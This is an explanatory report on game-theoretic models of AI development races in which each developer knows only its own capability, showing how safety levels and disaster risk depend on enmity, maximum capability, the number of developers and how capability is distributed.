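# Safety investment and capability in AI races with private information

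## What is an AI safety race with private information?

In an AI safety race, several developers, which may be companies, research teams or states, compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI system, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The race has private information when each developer knows its own strength but can only guess at the others'. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

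In a simple example, two developers, A and B, are racing to release an AI system. A could spend the next six months testing its system and releasing it in stages, or it could skip most of that and launch. Skipping the tests makes it more likely that A comes first, but also that something goes badly wrong. A's incentive to skip them depends on how far along B is. If B is far behind, A can run the tests and still win. If B is far ahead, skipping them may not help. If the two are close, A may lose the race by running them. But neither developer knows how far along the other is.

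The wartime atomic bomb project was a race of this kind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that the physicist Edward Teller feared a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. The American government continued, partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Competitors also have reason to hide their progress from each other, since even a proof-of-concept demonstration can motivate a rival. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that did not appear on most maps.

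### Capability, safety and performance

Much of the theory starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that set out the basic model. *AI & Society* published a version in 2016, and its abstract added that the model points towards safer development only if its results persist in more realistic models. Economists still cite the paper as a starting point, for instance in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

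The model has n developers. Each has a capability, x, which is how well it would do in the race if it took no safety precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes capability as the speed that a firm's talent, money and other resources would allow. Each developer then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system works without disaster if it wins. A developer that wins with s = 0.85 therefore runs a 15 percent risk of disaster.

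Safety costs speed. What a developer has left for the race is its performance, k, and in the basic model

k = x − s.

A developer with capability 1.5 that takes every precaution has a performance of 0.5. If it lowers its safety level to 0.6, its performance rises to 0.9. Performance can be negative, since only how developers rank against each other matters.

Capabilities lie between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). A developer can gain at most one unit of performance by dropping its precautions, and how much that matters depends on μ. With two developers and capability spread evenly over the range, the average gap between them is μ/3. If μ is 9, that gap is 3, and abandoning safety altogether makes up a third of it. If μ is 0.6, the gap is 0.2, and the gain from abandoning safety is five times as large (the text's own calculation). Skill therefore decides the race when μ is high, but dropping precautions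 can decide it when μ is low.

The last part of the model is the developers' payoffs. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount a developer loses when somebody else succeeds. A developer with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster at e = 0.4 and just as bad at e = 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because the competitors are already enemies or because the prize is so large that losing it is dangerous even to a competitor with no particular quarrel. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe developers that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

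With two developers, A's expected payoff is

s_A × P(A wins) + (1 − e) × s_B × P(B wins).

Suppose that e is 0.4 and both have chosen a safety level of 0.9. Winning is then worth 0.9 to A, and losing is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The difference of 0.36 gives A a reason to cut its precautions to get ahead. But cutting them also makes A less safe if it wins, and every result in the theory comes from weighing that loss against the gain from getting ahead.

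Disaster risk is the probability that the race ends in disaster, calculated before anyone's capability is determined. In the basic model, it equals 1 minus the winner's average safety level. Bova and colleagues observe that the payoffs fit not only extinction but also an accident that wrecks critical infrastructure and leads to a complete ban on the technology, since a ban would hurt all developers alike.

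### Bayesian games

In ordinary game theory, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own. This works when the players know what game they are playing, but in a race with private information, they have to guess each other's capability. Player A's best safety level then depends on B's capability, on what B believes about A, on what B thinks A believes about B, and so on.

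In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) found a way round this problem. He considered two firms in a price war, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources, and replaced their guesses about each other's guesses with a lottery. Before the firms act, chance assigns each of them a "type", which contains everything that the firm knows privately. Each firm sees only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery. The result is a game of complete information with a hidden first move, which can be analysed with the standard tools.

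In the safety race, a developer's type is its capability. The lottery draws capability from a distribution F that all developers share, which game theorists call a common prior. Manea's *Bayesian Games* formally defines a common prior as a single probability distribution over all the types, from which every player's beliefs are derived. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, Harsanyi defended the idea by arguing that apparent differences in prior belief come from differences in information that the model has left out. It is still a strong assumption for AI, because the developers have to agree on μ, the top of a range that nobody has seen.

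A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every type, here a safety level s(x) for every capability x. As Magazinnik explains in *Static Games of Incomplete Information*, a developer with capability 1.5 also needs a plan for the case in which it had 0.3, because its rivals do not know which type they face. Their actions therefore depend on the whole rule, and what the developer should do depends on their actions.

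A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is then a set of rules, one for each developer, that set its safety level based on its own capability, where no developer can do better by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. For every capability x, the safety level s(x) must give the developer the highest expected payoff, averaged over the capabilities its rivals might have. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Bayes' rule matters little in the basic race because the developers' capabilities are independent, so A learns nothing about B's capability from its own.

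### A race with two types

The small example below borrows a simplification from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026). That paper models two countries that either pause completely (s = 1) or race (s = 0.85), and safety reduces capability. The example uses different numbers, and its results were calculated for this report.

Each of two developers is either weak (x = 1) or strong (x = 1.5), and chooses either full safety (s = 1) or reduced safety (s = 0.6). Their performance is then:

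| | Full safety | Reduced safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The developer with the higher performance wins, and a coin flip decides ties. Enmity is 1, so a developer that loses gets nothing, and each developer's payoff is its chance of winning times its safety level.

A weak developer loses to a strong one whatever it does, so its choice of safety level matters only against another weak developer. Reducing safety is then better whatever the rival does. If the rival chooses full safety, the developer wins by reducing safety, which is worth 0.6, whereas choosing full safety too gives it a coin toss worth 0.5. If the rival reduces safety, the developer loses and gets nothing at full safety, but reducing safety gives it a coin toss worth 0.3.

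A strong developer beats every weak rival even at full safety, so it only has to worry about a strong one. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be strong and on what a strong rival would do. The middle columns give its expected payoff from full safety and then from reduced safety.

| Chance that the rival is strong | If a strong rival takes full safety | If a strong rival reduces safety | What strong developers do in equilibrium | Disaster risk |
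|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 or 0.60 | 0.50 or 0.45 | Full safety | 10% |
| 70% | 0.65 or 0.60 | 0.30 or 0.39 | Either, if both do the same | 3.6% or 40% |
| 90% | 0.55 or 0.60 | 0.10 or 0.33 | Reduced safety | 40% |

A strong developer has the same capability in every row, but it switches from full to reduced safety as its belief about the rival changes. At 70 percent, its best choice also depends on the rival's rule. Full safety is the best reply if the rival's rule is full safety when strong, and reduced safety is the best reply if the rival's rule is to cut safety. This ambiguity disappears when capability is spread evenly over a range instead of taking one of two values. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that their version of the race with private information has only one symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which both developers follow the same rule.

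The example also illustrates the main dispute in this literature, which is whether stronger developers are more careful. The strong developer is more careful than the weak one when strong rivals are not too common, because it can give up some of its lead to improve safety. When strong rivals are very common, it has no such lead and behaves like the weak developer.

### What the basic model assumes

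Armstrong and colleagues build their race on five assumptions:

- Chance draws each developer's capability independently, and every value from 0 to μ is equally likely.
- One unit of safety costs one unit of performance, for every developer and at every level.
- The developer with the highest performance wins for certain.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster.
- Everyone chooses a safety level once, and nobody revises it as the race goes on.

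The independence assumption excludes a breakthrough that helps all developers at once, and the even spread excludes a field with one very large laboratory and many small ones. Because the trade-off for safety is fixed, a strong developer must give up as much as a weak one for the same precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the better performer always wins, because research involves luck. They replace it with a parameter m, called decisiveness, which sets how reliably the better performer wins. They also let the loser's precautions count, since real races often involve a series of tests, each of which can go wrong.

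Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the single move is less restrictive than it looks. Developers might reach the same point gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others until none gains by going further. This describes how the equilibrium could arise, but it doesn't allow for a developer that learns about its rivals along the way.

Some smaller assumptions also matter. The model assumes that all developers feel the same enmity towards each other and know exactly how much protection a given safety level provides. No AI company can claim to know this today. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity, uncertainty about safety levels and fuzzy information about capability as refinements, but set them aside because the simple model is "enough to gain useful insights".

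The models vary what developers know about capability. With no information, developers do not know any capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. With private information, each developer knows its own capability and only the distribution of the others'. With public information, every developer knows everyone's capability. Only the private case needs a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it closer to real technology races, in which states guard their progress closely. The danger of the race differs across the three cases.

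### Three meanings of "invests more in safety"

Whether a stronger developer "invests more" in safety depends on the measure. The simplest measure is the safety level, s(x). A second is the share of capability that the developer gives up, which is s(x)/x in the basic model. A third is the chance that the developer causes a disaster, which is its chance of winning times 1 − s(x).

The three measures can rank developers differently. Suppose that a weak developer has capability 0.5 and safety level 0.4, and a strong one has capability 2 and safety level 0.8. The strong developer has twice the safety level, but it gives up 40 percent of its capability while the weak one gives up 80 percent. If the strong developer wins nine races in ten, it causes a disaster in 18 percent of races (0.9 × 0.2), compared with 6 percent (0.1 × 0.6) for the weak one. A regulator deciding which developer to watch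 should care about the probability of causing a disaster. Most of the theorems are about the safety level, so from here on, "more safety" means a higher safety level unless stated otherwise.

In the private-information case, Armstrong and colleagues find that the safety level rises with capability, up to a maximum of 1. The question is why it rises, and whether it still does when capability is distributed differently, when luck can decide the race, when losers can cause disasters, when safety requires a larger or smaller sacrifice, or when developers can watch each other and adjust.

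## How does a developer choose its safety level when only it knows its capability?

In the basic model with private information, a developer sets its safety level by dividing its capability by a number that depends only on enmity and on how many developers are racing:

s(x) = x / (e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two developers and an enmity of 1, that number is 2. A developer with capability 0.9 then chooses a safety level of 0.45, and a developer with capability 0.3 chooses 0.15. Armstrong and colleagues found the rule by working out who wins, then finding the safety level at which a developer's loss from another small cut in safety equals its gain.

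### Who wins

Armstrong and colleagues look for a symmetric equilibrium, where all developers follow the same rule and differ only in capability. They assume that performance, x − s(x), rises with capability. Otherwise a more capable developer could be less likely to win, and it would do better to destroy some of its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not need this assumption because they prove that, with two developers, performance rises with capability in any equilibrium.

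The most capable developer therefore always wins. It would also have won if every developer had taken full precautions, because subtracting one unit from everyone's capability leaves the ranking unchanged. The developers all give up safety anyway, because one that kept full precautions on its own could fall behind weaker rivals.

A developer then wins if all its rivals are less capable. Every capability from 0 to μ is equally likely, so a developer with capability x beats any one rival with probability x/μ and all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/μ)^(n − 1). If μ is 1, a developer with capability 0.9 wins with probability 0.9 against one rival and 0.66 against four.

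### What a small cut gains and costs

Suppose that there are two developers, that e and μ are both 1, and that the rival sets its safety level at half its capability. A developer with capability 0.9 has also chosen half, 0.45, and is considering a cut to 0.44.

The cut would raise the developer's performance from 0.45 to 0.46. The rival's performance is half its capability, so the developer would also beat a rival with a capability between 0.90 and 0.92, which it has a 2 percent chance of facing. When enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing and winning is worth the developer's safety level, about 0.45. The gain is therefore 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009.

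The developer would have won 90 percent of races anyway, and cutting safety makes a disaster one percentage point more likely in each of them. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, which equals the gain, so the developer has no reason to cut safety (the text's own calculation).

When enmity (e) is below 1, a developer still gets something if it loses, so it gains less by cutting safety to win. A small cut in safety only takes it past rivals that were just ahead. These rivals have almost the same capability and follow the same rule, so they also have almost the same safety level, s. The developer gets s if it wins and (1 − e)s if such a rival wins, so it gains e × s by overtaking the rival. This gain comes only from enmity, because the two are about equally careful.

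The same comparison works for any number of developers. If a developer cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its performance rises by ε. This takes it past rivals whose capability is higher than its own by up to ε/(1 − s′(x)), where s′(x) is the slope of the rule, meaning how much the safety level rises with each unit of capability. In the example the slope is 1/2, which is why a cut of 0.01 was enough to pass rivals up to 0.02 ahead. The probability that the strongest rival falls in this range is the width of the range times (n − 1)x^(n − 2)/μ^(n − 1). This gives

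gain = e s(x) × (n − 1)x^(n − 2)/μ^(n − 1) × ε/(1 − s′(x))

cost = (x/μ)^(n − 1) × ε.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

Suppose safety is a fixed share of capability, s(x) = ax. The slope is then a, and the equation becomes e(n − 1)a = 1 − a. Its solution is a = 1/(e(n − 1) + 1), which is the rule at the start of this section.

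Other rules also satisfy the equation, but each contains an extra term that grows without limit as capability approaches 0, and a safety level must be between 0 and 1. This leaves only the proportional rule, which agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' proof that the race has a single symmetric equilibrium.

A developer that gains nothing from a small cut in safety might still gain from a large one. The table shows whether this happens for the developer with capability 0.9, again with one rival that sets its safety level at half its capability. The calculation is this report's own.

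| Safety level | Performance | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.300 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.400 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 90% | 0.405 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.400 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.360 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.000 |

The developer could guarantee a win by cutting its safety level to 0.40, but it does slightly better by accepting a 10 percent chance of losing. Its payoff changes little near the best choice. Raising the safety level from 0.45 to 0.50 would reduce the payoff by about 1 percent, so a fairly small reward or penalty could persuade the developer to be more careful. The same check works for any n and e. If a developer with capability x chooses the performance of a developer with capability z, its payoff rises with z until z reaches x and then falls, so it does best by choosing the performance that matches its own capability.

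Under this rule, a developer reaches full safety when its capability equals the full-safety threshold, T = e(n − 1) + 1. A developer above T takes every precaution and keeps the rest of its capability as performance. Below T, every developer gives up the same share of its capability for safety, 1/T, so stronger developers have higher safety levels than weaker ones.

### The race as an auction

When enmity is 1, the race is mathematically the same as a first-price sealed-bid auction. In such an auction, each bidder knows how much it values the item but not how much the others do. All bidders bid in secret, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays its own bid. The comparison below is the text's own.

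| Auction | Race |
|---|---|
| What the item is worth to the bidder | Capability, x |
| The bid | Performance, k |
| The winner's profit (worth minus bid) | Safety level, s = x − k |
| A losing bidder's profit of 0 | The payoff of 0 when a rival wins |

A bidder that bids everything the item is worth makes no profit when it wins. Similarly, a developer that turns all its capability into performance has a safety level of 0, so it is certain to cause a disaster if it wins. The bidder does better by bidding less, and the developer does better by using some of its capability for safety, although this makes each less likely to win.

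Brown University's course notes *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) analyze an auction with n bidders whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. They prove that if the other bidders all bid (n − 1)/n of what the item is worth to them, a bidder's best reply is to do the same. Each bids half its value when there are two bidders and 80 percent when there are five, which leaves a profit of 20 percent for the winner of the five-bidder auction. In the race, a developer with capability x would likewise choose a safety level of x/n and have a performance of (n − 1)x/n, which is Armstrong and colleagues' rule at e = 1.

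Auction theory also explains the size of the bid. In equilibrium, a bidder bids what it expects the item to be worth to its strongest rival, assuming that every rival values the item less than it does. In the race, the safety level is therefore the lead that the developer expects to have if it is the most capable. If a developer with capability 0.9 is ahead of its one rival, the rival's capability is between 0 and 0.9, and 0.45 on average. The expected lead, and so the safety level, is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. The developer assumes that its rivals are weaker because its safety level matters only if it wins, and it wins only if they are weaker.

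Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the race with an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder gets the item. They note that contests like the one in their model converge to all-pay auctions as luck disappears. The highest bidder also wins a first-price auction, but the losers pay nothing. The basic model's payoffs match those of a first-price auction because only the winner can cause a disaster, so a loser's missing precautions do no harm and the loser has in effect paid nothing.

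The match is less exact in two ways. A bidder's profit has no upper limit, but a safety level cannot go above 1, so the comparison holds only for capabilities up to T. When enmity is below 1, a developer also benefits when a rival wins, as if each bidder owned a share of 1 − e in its rivals' profits. Such a bidder would bid less aggressively, just as a developer with low enmity cuts safety less.

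The race also differs from an auction in that nobody receives the safety that developers give up, whereas the seller receives the money that a bidder pays.

### How likely is a disaster?

Disaster risk is 1 minus the winner's average safety level. With two developers and e = μ = 1, the stronger developer has an average capability of 2/3. Its safety level is half its capability, so its average safety level is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3.

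The more capable developer is more careful, but it is again more likely to cause a disaster because it wins more often. A developer with capability 0.9 causes a disaster in about 50 percent of races, compared with about 26 percent for a developer with capability 0.3 (the text's own calculation).

For any n, the most capable of n developers has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1). If μ is below T, nobody reaches full safety, and everyone's safety level is capability divided by T. The winner's average safety level is therefore its average capability divided by T, and

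disaster risk = 1 − nμ/((n + 1)T), if μ < T.

If μ is above T, some developers take every precaution, and a disaster is possible only if the winner is not one of them. Since the winner is the most capable, all n developers must then be below T, which has a probability of (T/μ)^n. In that case, their capabilities are evenly spread between 0 and T, as in a race where the maximum capability is T. The first formula puts the risk in such a race at 1 − n/(n + 1), or 1/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives

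disaster risk = (T/μ)^n / (n + 1), if μ ≥ T.

Armstrong and colleagues obtain the same two formulas by integrating over the winner's capability.

### Enmity

Higher enmity makes overtaking a rival more valuable, so every developer below full safety cuts safety further. It also raises T, so fewer developers reach full safety. The table gives the safety level of a developer with capability 0.9 (the text's own calculation).

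| Enmity | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

In the rule, enmity and the number of rivals appear only as a product, e(n − 1). Four rivals at an enmity of 0.25 therefore have the same effect on a developer's safety level as one rival at an enmity of 1. For the same reason, an increase in enmity raises the disaster risk more when there are more rivals. If μ is 5, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 3.0 to 5.3 percent with two developers, and from 1.3 to 17 percent with five.

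Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States would presumably have accepted less risk in developing the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Bova and colleagues study a more specific method, a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give part of any extremely large profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, because the winner keeps less and some of the money goes to causes that the loser also values. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and a developer regards these donations as d times as bad as a disaster, its enmity falls to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). In the race with two developers, μ = 1 and e = 1, if d is 0.4, giving away half the prize lowers enmity to 0.63 and the disaster risk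 from 67 to 59 percent. Giving away 90 percent lowers enmity to 0.16, but the risk is still 42 percent (the text's own calculation). Bova and colleagues work mainly with publicly known capabilities, but the promise changes the payoffs in the same way when capabilities are private.

The risk remains high because, in this version of the model, developers don't choose full safety even when enmity is very low. As e approaches 0, T approaches 1, and a developer's safety level approaches its capability. With two developers and μ = 1, the risk falls only to 1/3. A developer with capability 0.5 could choose full safety, but it would then lose to every rival, including weaker ones with safety levels below about 0.5. Its expected payoff would fall from about 0.63 to 0.5, even though it cares little about who wins.

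At exactly e = 0, all developers choosing full safety is also an equilibrium, and it gives each of them the highest possible payoff. The jump in safety between almost no enmity and none disappears when luck affects the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, which includes luck, developers approach full safety as enmity approaches 0. The basic model is therefore not good evidence that friendly developers still run a one-in-three risk.

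### Maximum capability

A higher μ makes the race safer. With two developers and an enmity of 1, the disaster risk is 80 percent when μ is 0.6, 33 percent when μ is 2, and less than 2 percent when μ is 9 (the text's own calculation). Armstrong and colleagues explain that developers have less reason to skimp on precautions when it gains them only a small advantage. As μ approaches 0, they take no precautions.

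But the rule for the safety level does not depend on the maximum capability, μ. A developer with capability 0.9 chooses the same safety level whether μ is 1 or 100. This is again because its safety level matters only if it wins, so it can assume that its rivals are weaker and that their capabilities are evenly spread between 0 and its own, whatever μ is. A higher μ therefore makes the race safer only because developers tend to have higher capabilities.

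Developers therefore don't need to share the whole prior. They can disagree about μ and still follow the same rule, as long as they agree that capability is evenly spread. Other distributions lead to other rules.

Once μ is above T, the risk falls in proportion to 1/μ^n, so doubling μ divides it by 4 with two developers and by 32 with five. A disaster requires a weak winner, and the winner is weak only if every developer is weak, which becomes less likely as the range widens.

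Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change μ, because it depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion is to direct research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

### The number of developers

Adding a developer has two opposite effects on the danger. Every developer chooses a lower safety level, because it has more rivals to overtake and is less likely to win. But the most capable of five developers is usually more capable than the most capable of two, and more capable developers choose higher safety levels. Armstrong and colleagues find that the first effect is larger when μ is low, and that the second can be larger when μ is high. They also find that an extra developer always increases the danger when developers know everyone's capability or nobody's.

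Suppose enmity is 0.5. If μ is 1, going from two developers to five raises the disaster risk from 56 to 72 percent. If μ is 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

When μ = 5 and there are two developers, T is 1.5, so 30 percent of the possible capabilities are too low for full safety. With five developers, T is 3 and the figure is 60 percent, so each developer is twice as likely to cut its precautions. However, a disaster can happen only if every developer is below T, and the chance of this falls slightly, from 0.3² = 9 percent to 0.6⁵ = 7.8 percent. If they are all below T, the most capable of five is usually closer to T than the most capable of two, so the risk of disaster falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

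This holds only up to a point. The table extends the example to more developers, again with an enmity of 0.5 (the text's own calculation).

| Developers | Disaster risk if μ = 1 | Disaster risk if μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 68% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 72% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 76% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 80% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 83% | 17% |
| 20 | 91% | 55% |

When μ is 5, the risk is lowest with four developers and then rises. Each additional developer raises T by 0.5, and with nine developers T reaches 5, the maximum capability. With nine or more, no developer takes every precaution, and the risk approaches 100 percent as more join.

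The reversal also depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, five developers are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8. At an enmity of 1, μ has to be above about 7.3. At these thresholds, the risk with two developers is already low, at about 5 percent and 2.5 percent respectively. Going from two developers to five therefore makes the race safer only where it was already fairly safe. Since nobody has measured μ or enmity for AI, this is weak support for encouraging more companies to join.

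Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging developers to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. They think splitting developers up would help only in very specific situations, and the separated teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. According to the table, merging five developers into two would lower the risk if μ is 1 but more than double it if μ is 5. Merging all of them into one would end the race, so the remaining developer would have no reason to cut its precautions.

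These comparisons assume that each developer's capability is drawn independently from the same range, which is why the best of five is likely to be strong. But real newcomers may hire researchers from existing companies and compete with them for chips, so adding developers could make each one weaker. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that assumes a fixed pool of industry resources and finds that dividing it among more developers shifts resources towards speed. If developers share a fixed pool, the argument that more of them will produce a stronger and more careful winner no longer holds.

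## Why does the more capable developer choose more safety, and when does it choose less?

In the basic model, a more capable developer chooses more safety because it can give up part of its advantage to take precautions and still expect to win. This result depends on how capability is distributed. If several strong developers have almost the same capability, the strongest of them can choose the least safety.

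### How a developer spends extra capability

A developer divides extra capability between safety and performance in fixed proportions until its capability reaches the full-safety threshold, T. Above T, all extra capability goes to performance, so the share of total capability given up for safety falls. When T is 2, a developer with a capability of 1 or 2 gives up half of it for safety, while a developer with a capability of 4 gives up a quarter.

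A more capable developer puts part of its extra capability into safety because it wins more often, and so has more to lose from cutting safety than a weaker developer at the same safety level. With one rival and capabilities spread evenly, it has no more to gain from the cut, because a rival is as likely to be just ahead of a strong developer as just ahead of a weak one. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly explain that states that know they are near the top of the capability range can trade some performance for safety.

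The chance that a developer causes a disaster follows a different pattern. The table shows a race with two developers, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 (the text's own calculation).

| Capability | Safety level | Chance of winning | Chance of causing a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 75% | 19% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

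A regulator that could watch only one developer in this race should pick one of middling capability, because weak developers are reckless but rarely win, and the strongest, which do win, take every precaution. If the maximum capability were 1 or less, the regulator should pick the strongest developer.

### Why performance always rises

The claim that performance rises with capability is much more general than the claim that safety rises with capability, though the two are easy to confuse. Armstrong and colleagues assume the claim about performance, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove it.

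If a developer's capability rises by 0.1, it can have a safety level 0.1 higher at any given level of performance. The extra safety helps only if the developer wins, so it is worth 0.1 times the developer's chance of winning. That chance is greater at higher performance, so the extra safety is worth more there. A developer that already preferred the higher of two performance levels will now prefer it more strongly, so extra capability never leads it to choose a lower level. This is the text's own version of the argument, and it works for any distribution of capability, any number of rivals and any level of enmity.

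However, this does not determine how safety changes. If 0.1 of extra capability leads a developer to raise its performance by 0.15, its safety level must fall by 0.05. Whether the developer wants to do that depends on how many rivals the extra performance would let it overtake.

### The rule for any distribution

Let F(x) be the probability that a given rival has a capability below x, and let f(x) be the density, which measures how crowded the range is around x. A developer with capability x then beats all its rivals with probability F(x)^(n − 1). The gain and cost of cutting safety by a small amount ε are the same as in the basic model, except that F and f replace the even spread:

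gain = e s(x) × (n − 1)F(x)^(n − 2) f(x) × ε/(1 − s′(x))

cost = F(x)^(n − 1) × ε.

Setting them equal and writing a for e(n − 1) gives

s′(x) = 1 − a × (f(x)/F(x)) × s(x).

The solution that keeps safety between 0 and 1 at the bottom of the range is

s(x) = (the integral of F(t)^a from t = 0 to x) / F(x)^a,

as long as this does not exceed 1. With an even spread, F(t) is t/μ and the formula reduces to x/(a + 1), which is the basic rule. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a formula of the same form for two developers, but their F is a distribution of capability adjusted for luck.

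When enmity is 1, the safety level is still the lead the developer expects to have if it is the most capable. If nobody reaches full safety, the disaster risk is then 1 minus the average capability gap between the two strongest developers (the text's own calculation), so a race is dangerous when these two are usually close, however capable they are.

Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, call the two-developer version of this function the "mean-advantage-over-inferiors function", because it is the difference between x and the average of everything below x. They use it to study whether used-car owners pay for an appraisal. An owner who skips the appraisal gets only the average price of the unappraised cars, so the decision depends on how much better the car is than the cars below it.

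Bagnoli and Bergstrom show that this advantage rises with x if F is log-concave, meaning that the graph of its logarithm never gets steeper as x increases. The slope of that graph is f/F, the number of rivals right beside a developer divided by the number below it. If rivals are spread evenly, moving up by 0.01 increases the number below by 2 percent from a capability of 0.5, but by only 1 percent from a capability of 1. The ratio f/F falls as x increases, so F is log-concave for an even spread.

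The equation for s′ shows why a log-concave F is enough to keep safety from falling, for any number of developers and any enmity. Safety starts at 0 and rises at first. It can start to fall only if a × (f/F) × s grows past 1. When safety stops rising, s is momentarily constant, so the product can grow further only if f/F is increasing, which never happens when F is log-concave.

Many plausible distributions meet this condition. According to Bagnoli and Bergstrom, F is log-concave whenever the density falls as capability rises, as in a field with many weak developers and progressively fewer strong ones. It is also log-concave for the normal and lognormal distributions. In the lognormal, most values are small and a few are very large, so having a few large laboratories and many small ones doesn't by itself reverse the result.

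Stronger developers still choose higher safety levels than weaker ones when strong developers are more common, if the density rises smoothly. Suppose F(x) = (x/μ)^3. The density then grows with the square of capability, and the safety level is x/(3a + 1). With two developers and an enmity of 1, everyone is less careful, giving up a quarter of their capability for safety instead of half (the text's own calculation).

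### A crowded leading group

The result can reverse if the range of capabilities has a gap and probability is concentrated just above it. Suppose two developers have an enmity of 1. Each is equally likely to belong to a trailing group, with capability spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, or a leading group, with capability spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.84. The formula gives the following results (the text's own calculation).

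| Capability | Chance of winning | Safety level | Performance | Chance of causing a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.82 | 75% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 44% |
| 0.84 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.51 | 67% |

The weakest leader has twice the capability of the strongest trailing developer but the same performance. No developer's capability lies between theirs, so extra performance would not move the weakest leader past anyone, and it puts its whole advantage into safety. It expects to lose to any other leader, so if it wins, its rival must be in the trailing group. The average capability in that group is 0.2, so its expected lead is 0.60.

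The strongest leader can beat every possible rival, but half of them are almost as capable. The average capability across all possible rivals is 0.51, so its expected lead is 0.33. Its safety level is therefore little more than half that of the weakest leader, although its capability is 5 percent higher. Armstrong and colleagues write that when capabilities are private, taking risks is worthwhile only for a developer with low capability. But in this race, the most capable developer takes more risk than one that is slightly less capable.

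The reversal is larger when there are more rivals or more enmity. The next table keeps the same two groups (the text's own calculation).

| Developers | Enmity | Strongest trailing developer | Weakest leader | Strongest leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

With five developers and an enmity of 1, the strongest leader is less careful than a trailing developer with less than half its capability. The race is also more dangerous than with two developers, because the average gap between the top two shrinks from 0.35 to 0.09, which raises the disaster risk from 65 to 91 percent.

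The reversal also occurs when the leading group is wider. With two developers and leaders' capabilities running from 0.80 to 1.00, the strongest leader would choose a safety level of 0.45, below the weakest leader's 0.60. The difference disappears only when the leading group is as wide as the trailing one. Moving the leaders further ahead does not remove the reversal either, because each leader still faces competition from the other leaders. If their capabilities were between 2.00 and 2.04, the weakest leader would take every precaution, but the strongest would choose a safety level of 0.53.

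The prediction that a crowded leading group contains some very risky developers is more reliable than the prediction about which ones they are. In the race with two developers and an enmity of 1, the weakest leader's payoff is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. If it cut its safety level to 0.29, it would match the strongest leader's performance and be sure of winning, for a payoff of 0.29, so it barely prefers to be careful. The other leaders are almost as indifferent, and if all the leaders had exactly the same capability, they would have to choose their safety levels at random. To follow the rule, a developer would also need to know whether its capability was 0.80 or 0.84, and a real developer probably could not tell.

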